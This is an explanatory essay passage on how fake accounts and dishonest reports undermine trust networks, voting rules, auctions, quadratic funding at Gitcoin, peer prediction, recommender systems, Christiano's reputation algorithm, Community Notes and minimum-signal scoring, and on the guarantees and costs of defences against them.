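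Honest people can still be left out through no fault of their own. Dee may be, because she competes with Mal's accounts for Cal's three units. A second certification from Ann or Bob would help her only if the certifier had capacity to spare.

Advogato's limit holds because the site calculates a single flow for everybody. Some file-sharing systems instead calculate each account's score separately, as the maximum flow to that account from the person asking for the score. If an honest user trusts Mal with 5 units, each of 100 fakes behind Mal can have a score of 5, because each calculation starts again with all the units. No fake scores higher than Mal, but together they score 500, and each may be able to use its score to download files. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, point out that earlier definitions of "sybilproof" miss this.

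Loiseau notes that calculating flows separately also lets an attacker overtake a rival, although Stannat and colleagues class the method as safe against that too. Suppose the person asking trusts Mal with 5 units and Wen with 3, and Mal trusts Wen with 3. Wen's score is 6 and Mal's is 5. If Mal moves his link to Wen to a fake account that nobody trusts, Wen's score falls to 3, below Mal's, because no trust can reach Wen through the fake account.

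Ranking people by how many steps they are from the seed prevents this. Mal can't shorten the path to his own account by adding fakes. Anyone who ranks above him is closer to the seed, so their shortest path doesn't go through him and he can't lengthen it. But this method ignores most of the evidence, because someone with one endorsement from the seed ranks as high as someone with a hundred.

MeritRank, a more recent design, is designed to limit what attackers gain rather than prevent all gains. It reduces trust with each step away from the person asking, as the trust ages, and when the trust reaches a group of accounts through only one connection. Its developers tested it on records of interactions between participants in MakerDAO, a cryptocurrency organisation, and found that it limited what fake accounts could gain. The reductions also apply to honest people who are new to a network or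 know only one person there.

### Do fake accounts have few honest friends?

Methods that look for fake accounts on social networks assume that a malicious user can create many identities but will struggle to get many honest users to befriend them, an intuition Yu presents in *Distributed Computing Column 43*. If so, the network should have few links between honest and fake accounts, even if it has millions of fakes.

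Fake accounts made friends easily on Facebook. In 2011 Yazan Boshmaf and colleagues ran 102 automated accounts there for eight weeks. The accounts sent 8,570 friend requests, and people accepted 3,055 of them, or 36%. People accepted much more often when they already had friends in common with the fake account.

This matters because the guarantees limit bogus votes per link. In a network of a million users, one well-known method allows 10 to 30 bogus votes for every link between an honest and a fake account. With 3,055 links, that is roughly 30,000 to 90,000 votes. A later method designed for voting allows only about one per link, but about 3,000 bogus votes could still decide most online polls.

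Fakes also don't always cluster together. Researchers who studied more than half a million fake accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network, reported in 2011 that most had no links to other fakes and had befriended ordinary users instead. A method that looks for a separate region of fakes will miss such accounts, although an attacker has to win friends for each one individually.

The assumption held up better on Tuenti, a Spanish social network with about 11 million users. When staff checked the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked as most suspicious, about 90% were fake, compared with about 5% of the accounts they inspected because of user reports. The check showed that the method could find many fake accounts, but not how many well-connected ones it missed. Tuenti's attackers also had no reason to avoid a method that the site hadn't yet used.

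These results probably differ because some links take more effort or money to form than others. Accepting a friend request takes one tap, and many people accept requests from strangers. Endorsing someone's programming skills under your own name takes more thought, and building a record of completed sales takes money. Language models may weaken links that depend on conversation, since one attacker can now keep up friendly chats from hundreds of accounts.

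Even when attackers have befriended few honest people, these methods can mistake honest people for fakes. They work largely by measuring how well an account is connected to the seeds, and social networks contain many tight groups with few outside links. If all the seeds are in Madrid, a village whose residents mostly befriend one another can look much like a cluster of fakes. Choosing seeds from many communities helps, but the operator has to know those communities exist. Tuenti reduced the harm from these mistakes by having staff inspect the lowest-ranked accounts before suspending any of them.

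## Can the rules make honesty the best strategy?

Fake accounts and false reports would do less harm if the rules gave people no reason to use them. *Mechanism design* is the branch of economics that studies how to design rules under which self-interested participants do what the designer wants. A mechanism turns what participants do or report into an outcome, such as a ranking, a payment or a decision. It is *strategyproof* if no participant can gain by reporting falsely, whatever everyone else reports.

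The second-price auction is the simplest example of rules that make honesty the best strategy. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose Ann values a painting at $100. If the highest rival bid is $80, she pays $80 whether she bids $100 or $1,000, but if she bids less than $80, she misses the chance to buy the painting for less than it's worth to her. If the highest rival bid is $120, she can win only by paying $20 more than the painting is worth to her. So she can't do better than bidding $100, and she doesn't have to guess what anyone else will bid.

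### Why every voting rule has a weak spot

Honest voting is harder to guarantee. Suppose nine forum members choose between three logos, A, B and C, and the current logo, A, wins any tie. Four vote for A and four for B. Ann, the ninth, likes C best and A least. If she votes honestly for C, A wins the tie, so she does better by voting for B, which then wins.

Asking for full rankings and transferring Ann's vote to B once C is out would fix this example. But under that rule, voters can sometimes gain by changing which candidate goes out first. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that every such repair fails somewhere. Their theorem covers any rule that asks voters to rank the candidates and picks one winner without using chance. If voters may rank the candidates in any order, and at least three candidates can win, then one of two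 things is true:

- One particular voter is a dictator, whose favourite among the possible winners always wins.
- In at least one situation, some voter can get a winner they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

The theorem doesn't cover how often such situations arise. A single ballot rarely decides a large election, and a voter needs to know roughly how others are voting to gain from a dishonest ballot. But someone with a thousand accounts on a site that shows running totals has enough votes to change a result and can see how others are voting.

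Rules that fall outside the theorem's conditions can be strategyproof. A majority vote between two options is strategyproof. So are some rules that use chance, such as drawing one ballot at random and letting it decide, though Gibbard thought this left too much to luck.

Honesty can also be the best strategy when people's preferences are limited to a certain form. Suppose five members of a forum are setting a daily limit on posts, and each wants the limit to be as close as possible to their own ideal. The ideals are 2, 4, 6, 10 and 20, and the forum adopts the middle answer, 6. The member who wants 20 gains nothing by asking for 1,000, because the middle answer is still 6.

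All of these rules fail when people can create fake accounts. A strategyproof rule stops people from gaining by lying about what they want, but they may still gain by using extra accounts. Each one adds a vote in a majority decision or a ticket in a random draw. If the member who wants 20 posts a day adds four fake accounts that also ask for 20, the middle answer becomes 20.

### One bidder with two names

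Payments are another way around the theorem, as the second-price auction shows. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule extends that auction to several items at once. Bidders can bid on any combination of items, and the auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total value according to the bids. Each winner then pays the loss they cause the others:

payment = what the others could have had without this bidder − what they get now

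With a single item, this is the second-highest bid. The VCG rule is strategyproof as long as each person bids under one name.

Suppose a rival values two items at 10 as a pair and at nothing separately. An attacker called Mal values the pair at 8.

| | Mal bids honestly | Mal uses two false names |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's bid | 10 for the pair | 10 for the pair |
| Mal's bids | 8 for the pair | 10 for one item under each name |
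| Who gets the items | The rival, for 8 | Mal, for 0 |

Mal's two bids add up to 20, so they beat the rival's 10. Without the bid under Mal's first name, the best outcome for the other bidders would be worth 10, either to the rival or to Mal's second name. With that bid, their outcome still counts as 10, because the second name wins an item for which Mal bid 10. The first name therefore seems to cause the others no loss, so Mal pays nothing under it, and the same reasoning applies to the second name. The seller earns nothing, and the items go to the person who values them less.

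Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, proved that this problem has no complete solution. A rule is *false-name-proof* if everyone does best by bidding honestly under one name. No such rule can also be efficient, which means always giving the items to the people who value them most. Their proof shows that the two demands contradict each other. Here it is with numbers, for a rival who values a pair of items at 12:

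1. Two people each want a different item and value it at 10. An efficient auction has to give them the items, because 20 is more than 12. Either of them would still win with a value of just over 2, since 2 + 10 = 12, and would then pay no more than about 2. Someone who values the item at 10 can't pay more than that either, or they would gain by claiming to value it at just over 2.
2. One person wants both items and values each at 10. This person could pose as two people and pay about 4 in total, so the auction can't charge an honest bid more than that.
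3. One person wants both items and values each at 5. The rival values the pair more and should win. But by claiming to value each item at 10, this person gets both for about 4 and gains about 6, so honesty isn't the best strategy.

A seller who wants to resist false names therefore has to accept a worse allocation in some cases. The simplest option is to sell everything as one bundle in a second-price auction. The rival would then get both items for 10, even if two other people each valued one of them at 10. A more flexible design in Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara's *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (2000) did better than bundling in simulations, but it doesn't guarantee efficiency either. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a proof that, under reasonable conditions, the worst-case value from any false-name-proof auction of m items is at most 2/(m + 1)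 of the best possible, or 20% for nine items.

Bidders gain nothing from false names under the VCG rule when the items are substitutes, such as identical tickets where nobody values a second one more than the first. Mal's trick worked because the rival needed both items together.

Rules that make false names useless don't necessarily stop real people from colluding. In one of Yokoo and colleagues' examples, bidders gain nothing from false names, and two honest bidders win one item each and pay 8. If each instead pretends to want only the item they end up with, both pay nothing. Rules can also prevent gains from collusion but not from false names. If a seller sets a fixed price and draws the buyer at random from everyone willing to pay it, a group gains nothing by lying about what the item is worth to them, but one person can enter the draw a hundred times under different names.

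Reputation systems face a similar trade-off. *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems* (Tang, 2008) found that systems harder to manipulate tended to use less of the available information about whom to trust. Tang suggested blending two scoring methods and adjusting their weights to suit the site.

### Matching small gifts

Quadratic funding is a newer mechanism, and its designers knew from the start that fake accounts would be a problem. It is meant for things that benefit many people whether or not they pay, such as free software. If everyone gives only what the software is worth to them personally, the project gets too little. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed that a sponsor top up the gifts by this formula:

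match = (sum of the square roots of the gifts)² − sum of the gifts

Suppose 100 people give $1 each. The square roots of their gifts add up to 100, so the project receives 100 squared, or $10,000, of which $9,900 is the match. If one donor adds a cent, the project gets about a dollar more. Donors therefore keep giving until an extra dollar for the project is worth only a cent to each of them. Together, 100 such donors value that dollar at $1, so further spending is no longer worthwhile. The formula reaches this point without anyone having to know how much each person values the project. The proof assumes that donors act separately and ignore the cost of the match.

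It also assumes that the sponsor can tell donors apart. A single gift of $100 earns no match, because the square of its square root is $100. If the same donor sends $1 from each of 100 fake accounts, the match is $9,900. The donor may also own the project and so get the original $100 back. Real sponsors have limited budgets and scale the match down, but even a tenth of that match would be $990. Buterin and colleagues warn that without some control over fraud, the scheme becomes a "money pump".

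Real people can collude too, though they have to trust one another. Suppose 100 people agree to give $1,000 each to a sham project and share the proceeds. If the project receives a tenth of the full match, anyone who secretly keeps their $1,000 ends up about $800 better off, so the scheme may fail. Someone who controls 100 fake accounts doesn't face this risk. Collusion can also be easier to sustain in small groups. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) describes two project owners who back each other. If each has $100 and gives $50 to each project, both projects receive $200 under the full formula, and both owners double their money.

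A cleverer formula can't remove the problem. Joel_m and umarkhaneth give an argument for this in *Our Sybil Resistance Strategy for GG20*, written for the funding platform Gitcoin. Suppose a matching rule depends only on the donations and never gives anyone a larger match for splitting a donation between accounts. Ann and Bob then can't earn a larger match than one person who gave the same total, because their donations look the same as one person's split between two accounts. The same reasoning extends to a third donor, then a fourth, so no group can earn a larger match than a single donor who gave the whole amount. A single donor earns no match, so no group can earn one either.

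Square-root voting has the same weakness. Some cryptocurrency organisations let people vote with tokens, and counting only the square root of each account's tokens is supposed to limit the power of the rich. Someone with 10,000 tokens gets 100 votes from one account, but 10,000 votes by spreading the tokens over 10,000 accounts. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) calculates that under such a rule, an attacker could match the honest voting power at Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, for about $75,000, roughly 4,000 times less than if each token counted as one vote.

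### What happened at Gitcoin

Gitcoin ran its first quadratic funding round in February 2019, with $25,000 in matching money and about 200 donors. By its fifteenth round it had helped to direct $72 million to open-source software and other public goods, its founder Kevin Owocki writes in *[temp check] gtc retrospective* (2026). As the sums grew, so did the number of fake accounts. Gitcoin estimated how many there were by having people review a sample, and disqualified the accounts that its reviewers, rules and software flagged:

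| Round | Estimated share of donor accounts that were fake | Share of donor accounts disqualified |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6.4% | 5.3% |
| 12 | 16.4% | 27.9% |
| 13 | 14.1% | About 12% |
| 14 (mid-2022) | 22.1% | 35.8% |

In round 14, Gitcoin disqualified 16,073 of 44,886 accounts, but probably only about 9,900 accounts were fake. Even if it caught all of those, it also disqualified roughly 6,000 honest donors. Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* partly attributes this to a budget cut that saved at most $15,000 and reduced human review from 12,000 accounts to 3,000. Gitcoin estimated that it prevented $879,000 in fraud, though that may include matching money that honest donors had earned for their projects.

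Many of the fake accounts belonged to people who hoped the projects would later give free cryptocurrency to past donors, and having more accounts would get them more of it. They weren't trying to take the matching money, but their donations still distorted the match.

Gitcoin had already been encouraging donors to prove who they were. Those who linked other accounts, such as GitHub or Google, could raise the weight of their gifts in the match from 50% to 150%. But many donors found it too hard to collect enough of these proofs. A strict check also works against the purpose of quadratic funding, because it gives more influence to the minority who are willing to complete it.

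Gitcoin also changed the formula. Buterin had pointed out in a forum post, *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, that the match is really a sum over pairs of donors. Each pair contributes twice the square root of their two gifts multiplied together. Buterin's version shrinks a pair's contribution the more the two donors give to the same projects:

multiplier for a pair = M / (M + overlap)

The overlap between two donors is the square root of the product of their gifts to each project, summed over all projects. The sponsor chooses M. Two colluders cannot extract more than 2M, however much they give. With M set at $1, the 100 fake gifts of $1 would earn $4,950 instead of $9,900. That is still a large profit, because the total limit grows with the number of pairs, and an attacker can add pairs by creating more accounts.

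A later version, called cluster matching, reduces the match when a project's donors have similar donation patterns. Joel_m and umarkhaneth tested it on data from a round with about 4,000 donors by splitting the gifts of each project's ten biggest donors among fake accounts. In the worst case, 1,000 fake accounts raised a project's share of the funding by only 0.2 percentage points. They caution that they didn't try every strategy and that an attacker could make the accounts look less alike. Gitcoin combined cluster matching with software that scores each donor's past cryptocurrency transactions to estimate whether the donor is a real person.

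These defences disadvantage honest donors who are new or who care about only one project. In October 2025 Gitcoin and its partner Giveth ran two rounds that required donors to pass an identity check, matched only gifts over $1 and capped the match for each project. The founder of one project, Recon, complained that it ranked 5th in donations and 13th in number of donors, but 28th in matching money. An organiser explained in the replies to Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025) that only nine of Recon's donations had qualified for a match, and that four of those came from people who had supported no other project, though nothing in the exchange suggests fraud.

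The number of donors fell from 28,190 in late 2024 to 9,991 in April 2025 and 1,286 in October 2025. The defences probably weren't the main reason, since Gitcoin had used a similar combination throughout. Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective* points to a narrower choice of projects, a new platform and a general decline in this kind of funding. Other organisations still run quadratic funding, while Gitcoin is turning to local projects.

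Gitcoin's experience supports a limited version of the original idea. Identity checks and a modified formula kept the rounds going, but each change weakened the link between the match and the number of donors that the scheme was designed to create.

### Paying for reports that nobody can check

In auctions and funding rounds, people report what they want, whereas reviewers report what happened to them, which the site usually can't check. Paying reviewers whenever they agree with one another would push people with unusual experiences to lie. Suppose a diner who had a good meal at a restaurant expects an 80% chance that the next diner will report a good one. A diner who had a bad meal still expects a 60% chance, because most people like the place. If the site pays $1 for agreement, the disappointed diner earns 60 cents on average by reporting a good meal and 40 cents by telling the truth.

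Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed *peer prediction*, which pays each report for how well it predicts somebody else's. The site treats the report "good" as a forecast that the next diner has an 80% chance of reporting a good meal, and "bad" as a forecast of 60%. It then pays by a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which forecasters earn the most on average by stating what they really believe. One such rule is:

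payment in dollars = 1 − (forecast − result)²

The result is 1 if the next diner reports a good meal and 0 if not. If the next diner is honest, the average payments are:

| | Reports "good" | Reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Had a good meal | 84 cents | 80 cents |
| Had a bad meal | 72 cents | 76 cents |

Both diners do best by telling the truth. Honesty is therefore an *equilibrium*, meaning nobody gains by changing their behaviour while everyone else keeps to theirs. This guarantee is weaker than strategyproofness, under which honesty is best whatever the others do.

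Honesty isn't the only equilibrium. If everyone reports "good" however good the meal was, each of them earns 96 cents, and anyone who reports "bad" earns 84. Honest reviewers earn only about 82 cents on average, so always reporting "good" pays better, but it makes the reviews useless. A group of reviewers could agree to do this before they eat, and one person with many accounts could do it alone.

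Later designs make this kind of collusion less attractive. In the market described in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023), if all participants give the same uninformative report, everyone after the first earns nothing. But colluders could instead agree to swap the labels, so that everyone reports good meals as bad and bad ones as good. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that, in a large class of mechanisms that aren't given the probabilities in advance, honesty can't pay more than every such swap. The paper's own mechanism only ensures that honesty pays at least as much.

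People don't always behave as the theory predicts. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) cites laboratory experiments in which participants sometimes lied under peer prediction. The experimenters had told them only what each combination of answers would pay. A real site could also explain that honesty is the best strategy if others are honest, which might reduce lying.

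Outside payments are a bigger difficulty. In the restaurant example, lying costs the disappointed diner only 4 cents. The Amazon sellers who paid cash for reviews offered $6.24 on average, on top of a free product. To outweigh the cash alone, the site would have to multiply its payments by more than 150, to well over $100 per review. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) suggested balancing the budget by charging each payment to another reviewer, but few people would write reviews if they might have to pay for someone else's. Jian and MacKie-Mason note that payments between participants are impractical or unwelcome on most sites that rely on volunteers.

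## Can ratings be combined so that dishonest ones do little harm?

If a site can't pay reviewers more than a dishonest seller would, it can still decide how much each review counts. Fake accounts can swing both the average and the median rating, because both give every account the same weight. Better methods use more information, such as how useful a rater has been in the past or whether people who usually disagree have given the same rating.

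### Limiting each rater's influence

A recommender system uses other people's ratings to predict how much someone will like a film or a restaurant. In 2007 Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami proposed the *influence limiter*, which ties each rater's power over the predictions to how much their past ratings have helped. As Resnick and Sami explain in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, it works separately for each person who receives recommendations. For a user called Ann, the steps are:

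1. The system predicts whether Ann will like a film, and updates the prediction each time another user rates it.
2. When Ann rates the film herself, the system goes back over those updates. Users who made the prediction more accurate gain credit, and users who made it less accurate lose credit.
3. The system scales down each user's next rating so that, even in the worst case, it can't do more harm than that user's credit covers.

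Each account starts with a credit of c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the operator wants to withstand and c is the total damage it will tolerate. An account's harm can never exceed its help by more than c/n, so n fakes together can't do more than c of net damage. If c is 1, the equivalent of one completely wrong prediction, and n is 1,000, each new account starts with a credit of 0.001.

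An attacker can still build up credit with honest ratings and then use it for dishonest ones, like the seller who delivered fifty phone cases before cheating on a laptop. But by then his honest ratings have helped Ann almost as much as his dishonest ones can hurt her. A rater gains no credit by copying earlier raters, because copying doesn't improve the prediction. An attacker also can't create credit by having one fake rater spoil a prediction and another repair it, because the first loses at least as much credit as the second gains.

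This protection also means that the system largely ignores honest newcomers at first. The system can scale a rating down by moving the prediction only part of the way, by a fraction equal to the rater's credit. Suppose an honest rater with full influence would reduce the error by 0.1 per film. Their credit then grows by 10% with each film, so it takes about 73 films to get from 0.001 to full influence. To withstand a million fakes instead of a thousand, the operator would have to make honest newcomers wait about 145 films.

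In general, the amount of information the system discards from each honest rater grows with the logarithm of n/c. Resnick and Sami proved that any method with the same guarantee must discard about this much in the worst case, because a well-informed rater looks like a random guesser until there are enough ratings to tell them apart. A recommender that had to withstand unlimited fake accounts would have to ignore every rater, so the operator still needs some limit on how many accounts an attacker can open.

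The influence limiter's guarantee also covers only the immediate effect of each rating. Recommenders often use ratings to work out which users have similar tastes, so a false rating can also spoil later predictions.

### A guarantee for every honest group

The influence limiter works only if Ann rates many items that the same people have also rated, but in a large marketplace she may rarely see the same reviewer twice. Paul Christiano, then a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, designed a system for this case that lets users pool their experience without knowing whom to trust. The main theorem is in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014), and his 2016 conference paper of the same title presents the system with payoffs between −1 and 1.

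In each round, a user has a chance to interact with a merchant, a restaurant or another user, and the system accepts or rejects the interaction. A rejected interaction has a value of 0. An accepted one has a value between −1 and 1, and the user reports the result. Let H be any group of users who follow the rules and report truthfully. Everyone else can lie and coordinate, and they may outnumber H.

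The theorem compares H's results with what its members would have earned if they had known one another from the start, accepted every interaction within the group and refused all others. When users are choosing merchants, H also includes the merchants that are worth dealing with. On average over the system's random choices:

H's total payoff ≥ payoff from dealing only within H − constant × ∛(N × T²)

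N is the number of participants, including merchants, and T is the number of proposed interactions. The last term is the loss from not knowing who is honest. It grows more slowly than T, so the loss per interaction shrinks over time. The table shows this loss per interaction if the constant is 1 and everyone is equally active. The theorem doesn't give the constant, so only the trend in the table is reliable.

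| Proposed interactions per participant | Loss per honest user's decision, if half of users are honest | If a tenth are honest |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 64,000 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

An interaction is worth at most 1, so a loss of 1.00 means the theorem gives no useful guarantee yet. But the figures don't depend on the size of the site, so with the same share of honest users, a site with a million participants needs no more interactions per participant than a site with a thousand.

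The guarantee also holds when individual results provide very little information. Suppose Ann can do Bob a favour that leaves her worse off by 1 and him better off by slightly more than 1 on average, but often gives him nothing. If Bob reports no benefit, he may have been unlucky, Ann may not have done the favour, or Bob may be lying. Nobody else can tell which, yet honest users can still do nearly as well as if they had known one another from the start.

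### How the algorithm works

For each pair of participants, the algorithm stores a probability of allowing them to interact. Every probability starts at 1. After each report, the algorithm updates the probabilities:

new probability = (1 − join − cut) × old probability + join

A high "join" value pushes the probability towards 1, and a high "cut" value pushes it towards 0. If the old probability is 50%, join is 20% and cut is 10%, the new probability is 55%.

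A learning program chooses the join and cut values. It considers possible groups of participants and tends to join pairs within a group and cut pairs that link a member to an outsider. It learns from one result at a time, and over many rounds it is mathematically guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best fixed adjustment chosen in hindsight.

This is enough to protect H, because its members can't earn much less than they would by dealing only with one another. If they did, joining them to one another and cutting them off from outsiders would have raised their payoff a lot. But that is a fixed adjustment, and under the learning program's guarantee, no fixed adjustment could have improved the results by much.

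The same argument works for any group, so the guarantee covers every honest group at once, and the algorithm never has to identify the honest users. The guarantee also allows for differences in taste. People who love spicy food and people who hate it can each be a group H, and each group gets recommendations nearly as good as if it had pooled only its own ratings.

The argument holds even if a dishonest majority lies, because the adjustment for H changes only the decisions made for H's members. In all other rounds, the adjusted rule makes the same decisions as the algorithm, so the outsiders' reports cancel out of the comparison. A program that maximised everyone's reported satisfaction wouldn't have this protection, because if a thousand fake accounts reported that they were delighted with a bad merchant, it would count those reports as success.

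A hundred users can form about 10^30 groups, so the learning program can't examine each one. It instead uses a table of probabilities for pairs of participants, and finds the best table by *semidefinite programming*, a standard method for solving certain optimisation problems over tables of numbers. *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (Christiano, 2017) simplified the rest of the algorithm. The newer version sets the probability directly to join / (join + cut), the value that the earlier version's adjustment would leave unchanged, with a small chance of allowing the interaction anyway so that it keeps learning.

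When both sides of an interaction have something at stake, the theorem also requires either that the two can pay each other or that honest pairs gain equally on average, as when each is equally likely to need a favour. In the second case, the system tracks debts with an internal currency. Attackers could hoard an ordinary currency until honest users ran out and had to stop dealing with one another, so Christiano made each unit more valuable to a user the fewer units they have left. Nobody runs out completely, and the system gives less weight to the interests of users with large debts.

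### Why the system has not caught on

No large website is known to use the algorithm, and Christiano describes it as far from practical. It has to solve a large optimisation problem at every step, and the time this takes grows faster than the square of the number of users. It also assumes that interactions happen one after another, with each result available before the next decision, but a busy marketplace handles thousands at once.

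With plausible figures for the favour example, the theorem's guarantee becomes useful only after tens of thousands of interactions per user. Some of this is unavoidable. Christiano proved that every method must sometimes lose about √(N × T), because it takes that much experience to tell good participants from bad ones. Matching this limit and counting only interactions that involve an honest user could cut the requirement to hundreds.

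The algorithm also can't identify the best of a hundred merchants, which is what most shoppers want to know. It only determines whether Ann should buy from a particular one.

Free accounts are a more basic problem. The possible loss rises with every dishonest account, and fakes can add to it by interacting with one another. If an attacker multiplies both participants and interactions by eight, the possible loss also grows eightfold. The paper concedes that its limits are too weak to discourage attackers from creating fake accounts in bulk, and suggests a refundable deposit large enough to cover the damage a newcomer could do. For sites that know who is friends with whom, the 2017 version has a tighter limit, which depends on how many of the honest users' friends are dishonest. This limit helps only if fake accounts have trouble befriending honest users, and those on Facebook had little trouble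 doing so.

The theorem also assumes honesty without ensuring that it is rewarded. In some versions, users who understate how much they gained pay less to their partners. Others stop dealing with them if they do this too often, but they can still gain from a little lying. Christiano shows that in general no system can provide the same guarantee and also make honesty everyone's best strategy.

### Agreement between opposing camps

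Christiano's system can give each group a different answer, but some decisions have to be the same for everyone. Community Notes, which X began testing in 2021 under the name Birdwatch, lets volunteers write short notes that correct a misleading post or add context. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Under a majority vote, the larger political camp would control which notes are shown.

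X uses *bridging-based ranking* instead, which favours notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. Its published formula predicts each rating from four parts:

rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software finds the numbers that best fit all the ratings. It infers viewpoints from who agrees with whom, without data on party membership, and gives opposing camps numbers with opposite signs. When a rater and a note are on the same side, their viewpoint numbers multiply to a positive number, so the model predicts a good rating, and that rating raises the note's quality score only a little. To get a high quality score, a note needs good ratings that shared viewpoints don't explain. In the basic version of the formula, X shows a note once its score reaches 0.40.

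Suppose 80 raters belong to one camp and 20 to the other:

| | Partisan note | Broadly liked note |
|---|---|---|
| Larger camp finds it helpful | 100% | 70% |
| Smaller camp finds it helpful | 0% | 70% |
| All raters | 80% | 70% |
| Average of the two camps | 50% | 70% |

A majority vote ranks the partisan note first. If the camps' viewpoints are equal and opposite and all raters are equally lenient, the quality score roughly follows the last row, so the broadly liked note ranks first. Adding 1,000 accounts to the larger camp would hardly help the partisan note, because they would only confirm that its own side likes it.

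An attacker would do better with accounts in the smaller camp. If 20 fake accounts there rated the partisan note helpful, that camp's approval would rise from 0% to 50% and the average of the two camps to 75%, enough to beat the broadly liked note. But the software would place the fake accounts in that camp only after they had rated many other notes as its members do. X also asks contributors for a phone number and leaves out raters whose past ratings too often differed from the final outcome.

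Allen and colleagues (2024) checked a sample of the notes about COVID-19 vaccines that got through and found about 97% of them accurate. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) compared posts that received notes with similar posts that didn't, and estimated that a note cut later reposts by about 46%. Over a post's whole life the reduction was only about 12%, because most of the sharing had happened before the note appeared.

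The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, found in 2025 that more than 90% of notes had not reached the public. Many of them probably didn't deserve to. But when the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election that had accurate notes, X was not showing the notes on 209 of them. Agreement between camps is only a rough guide to accuracy, since a true note can fail because one side dislikes it, and both sides can share a mistake.

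The need for broad support also makes it easier to block a note than to promote one. An attacker who wants to hide a correction needs only enough accounts in one camp to make that camp appear to reject it. Truong and colleagues (2025) simulated the algorithm and found that 5% to 20% of raters could suppress the helpful notes they targeted. The data were artificial, so the simulation shows a weakness in the formula but not how often anyone exploits it.

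There is less evidence about real manipulation. *Wired* reported in 2023 that some contributors were coordinating their votes. Elon Musk, who owns X, complained in February 2025 that governments and news organisations were manipulating Community Notes, but gave no evidence. Since 2025 X has also let AI programs propose notes, though people's ratings still decide which ones appear. If the programs write more notes than volunteers can rate, Community Notes will run short of attention, as curl did.

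### Ranking by the weakest signal

Community Notes depends heavily on one kind of evidence, so an attacker who learns to imitate both camps can defeat it. In *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, Prost (2026) combines several signals and scores each account by its lowest one. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors treat HIV with several drugs at once because a virus that resists one is usually still vulnerable to the others. Similarly, a trick that raises one signal shouldn't help if it lowers another.

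Suppose a site scores researchers on two signals: how often others cite them and how trustworthy those others are. An attacker would score 0.4 and 0.6 by behaving honestly, but can also buy citations from fake accounts. Each unit of fake citations raises the citation signal by 2, lowers the trust signal by 1 and costs 0.2.

If the site averages the two signals, each unit of citations the attacker buys raises the score by 0.5, for a profit of 0.3 after the cost, so he gains more by buying more. If the site uses the minimum, buying citations helps only until the two signals are equal, at about 0.533, which takes one-fifteenth of a unit. Subtracting the cost leaves the attacker with 0.52, a gain of 0.12 over the honest score of 0.4. Buying more lowers the trust signal, and the score falls with it.

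The minimum fails if the trick raises both signals. Suppose each unit adds 2 to the first and 1 to the second, again at a cost of 0.2:

| Units of the trick | Net gain, average, trick (+2, −1) | Net gain, minimum, trick (+2, −1) | Net gain, minimum, trick (+2, +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/15 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.3 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 3.0 | −11.8 | 8.2 |

Prost's Theorem 1 generalises this to any number of signals and tricks. It calls a set of weights admissible if, when the site averages the signals with those weights, no trick raises the average by more than it costs. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. For an attacker facing the minimum rule, there are two possibilities:

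- If no admissible weights exist, some mix of tricks raises every signal by more than it costs, and the attacker's gain has no limit.
- If admissible weights exist, the attacker's best result is the lowest weighted average of the honest signals that any admissible weights produce. The gain can't be more than the difference between the attacker's highest and lowest honest signals. It is zero exactly when some admissible weights use only the attacker's weakest signals.

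In the first version of the example, weights are admissible if they put at most 40% on the citation signal. The lowest weighted average is then 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52, which matches the direct calculation. The (+2, +1) trick raises the weighted average by at least 1 per unit under every possible weighting, which is more than the cost of 0.2, so no weighting is admissible.

A weighted average with 40% on citations and 60% on trust would have stopped the first trick, while taking the minimum still lets the attacker gain 0.12. But to choose those weights, the operator would need to know in advance what each trick does and what the attacker gives up to use it. Taking the minimum works without that knowledge, as long as safe weights exist. To ensure that they do, the operator still has to find signals that are hard to raise together.

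The theorem assumes that every unit of a trick has the same effect, but real signals have an upper limit. "No limit" therefore means that the gain keeps growing until this assumption fails. Prost also proves a version for tricks whose effects vary, but it covers only small amounts of cheating.

### What the minimum costs honest users

Prost applied the idea in MagMell, a design, not yet built, for a network where scientists publish first and readers judge the work afterwards. MagMell uses ten signals, most of which lower an account's rank only when its behaviour is unusual, such as when it trades citations with the same few people. The main score comes from how widely others cite or use an author's work.

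The simulations compared four ways of combining the signals. The table shows how closely the ranking of honest accounts matched their true quality, where 1 is a perfect match. It also shows by how many percentage points attacks changed the rank of a newcomer with one strong paper, before subtracting the cost of the attack.

| | Minimum | Average | Geometric mean | Main score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
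| Match with true quality | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
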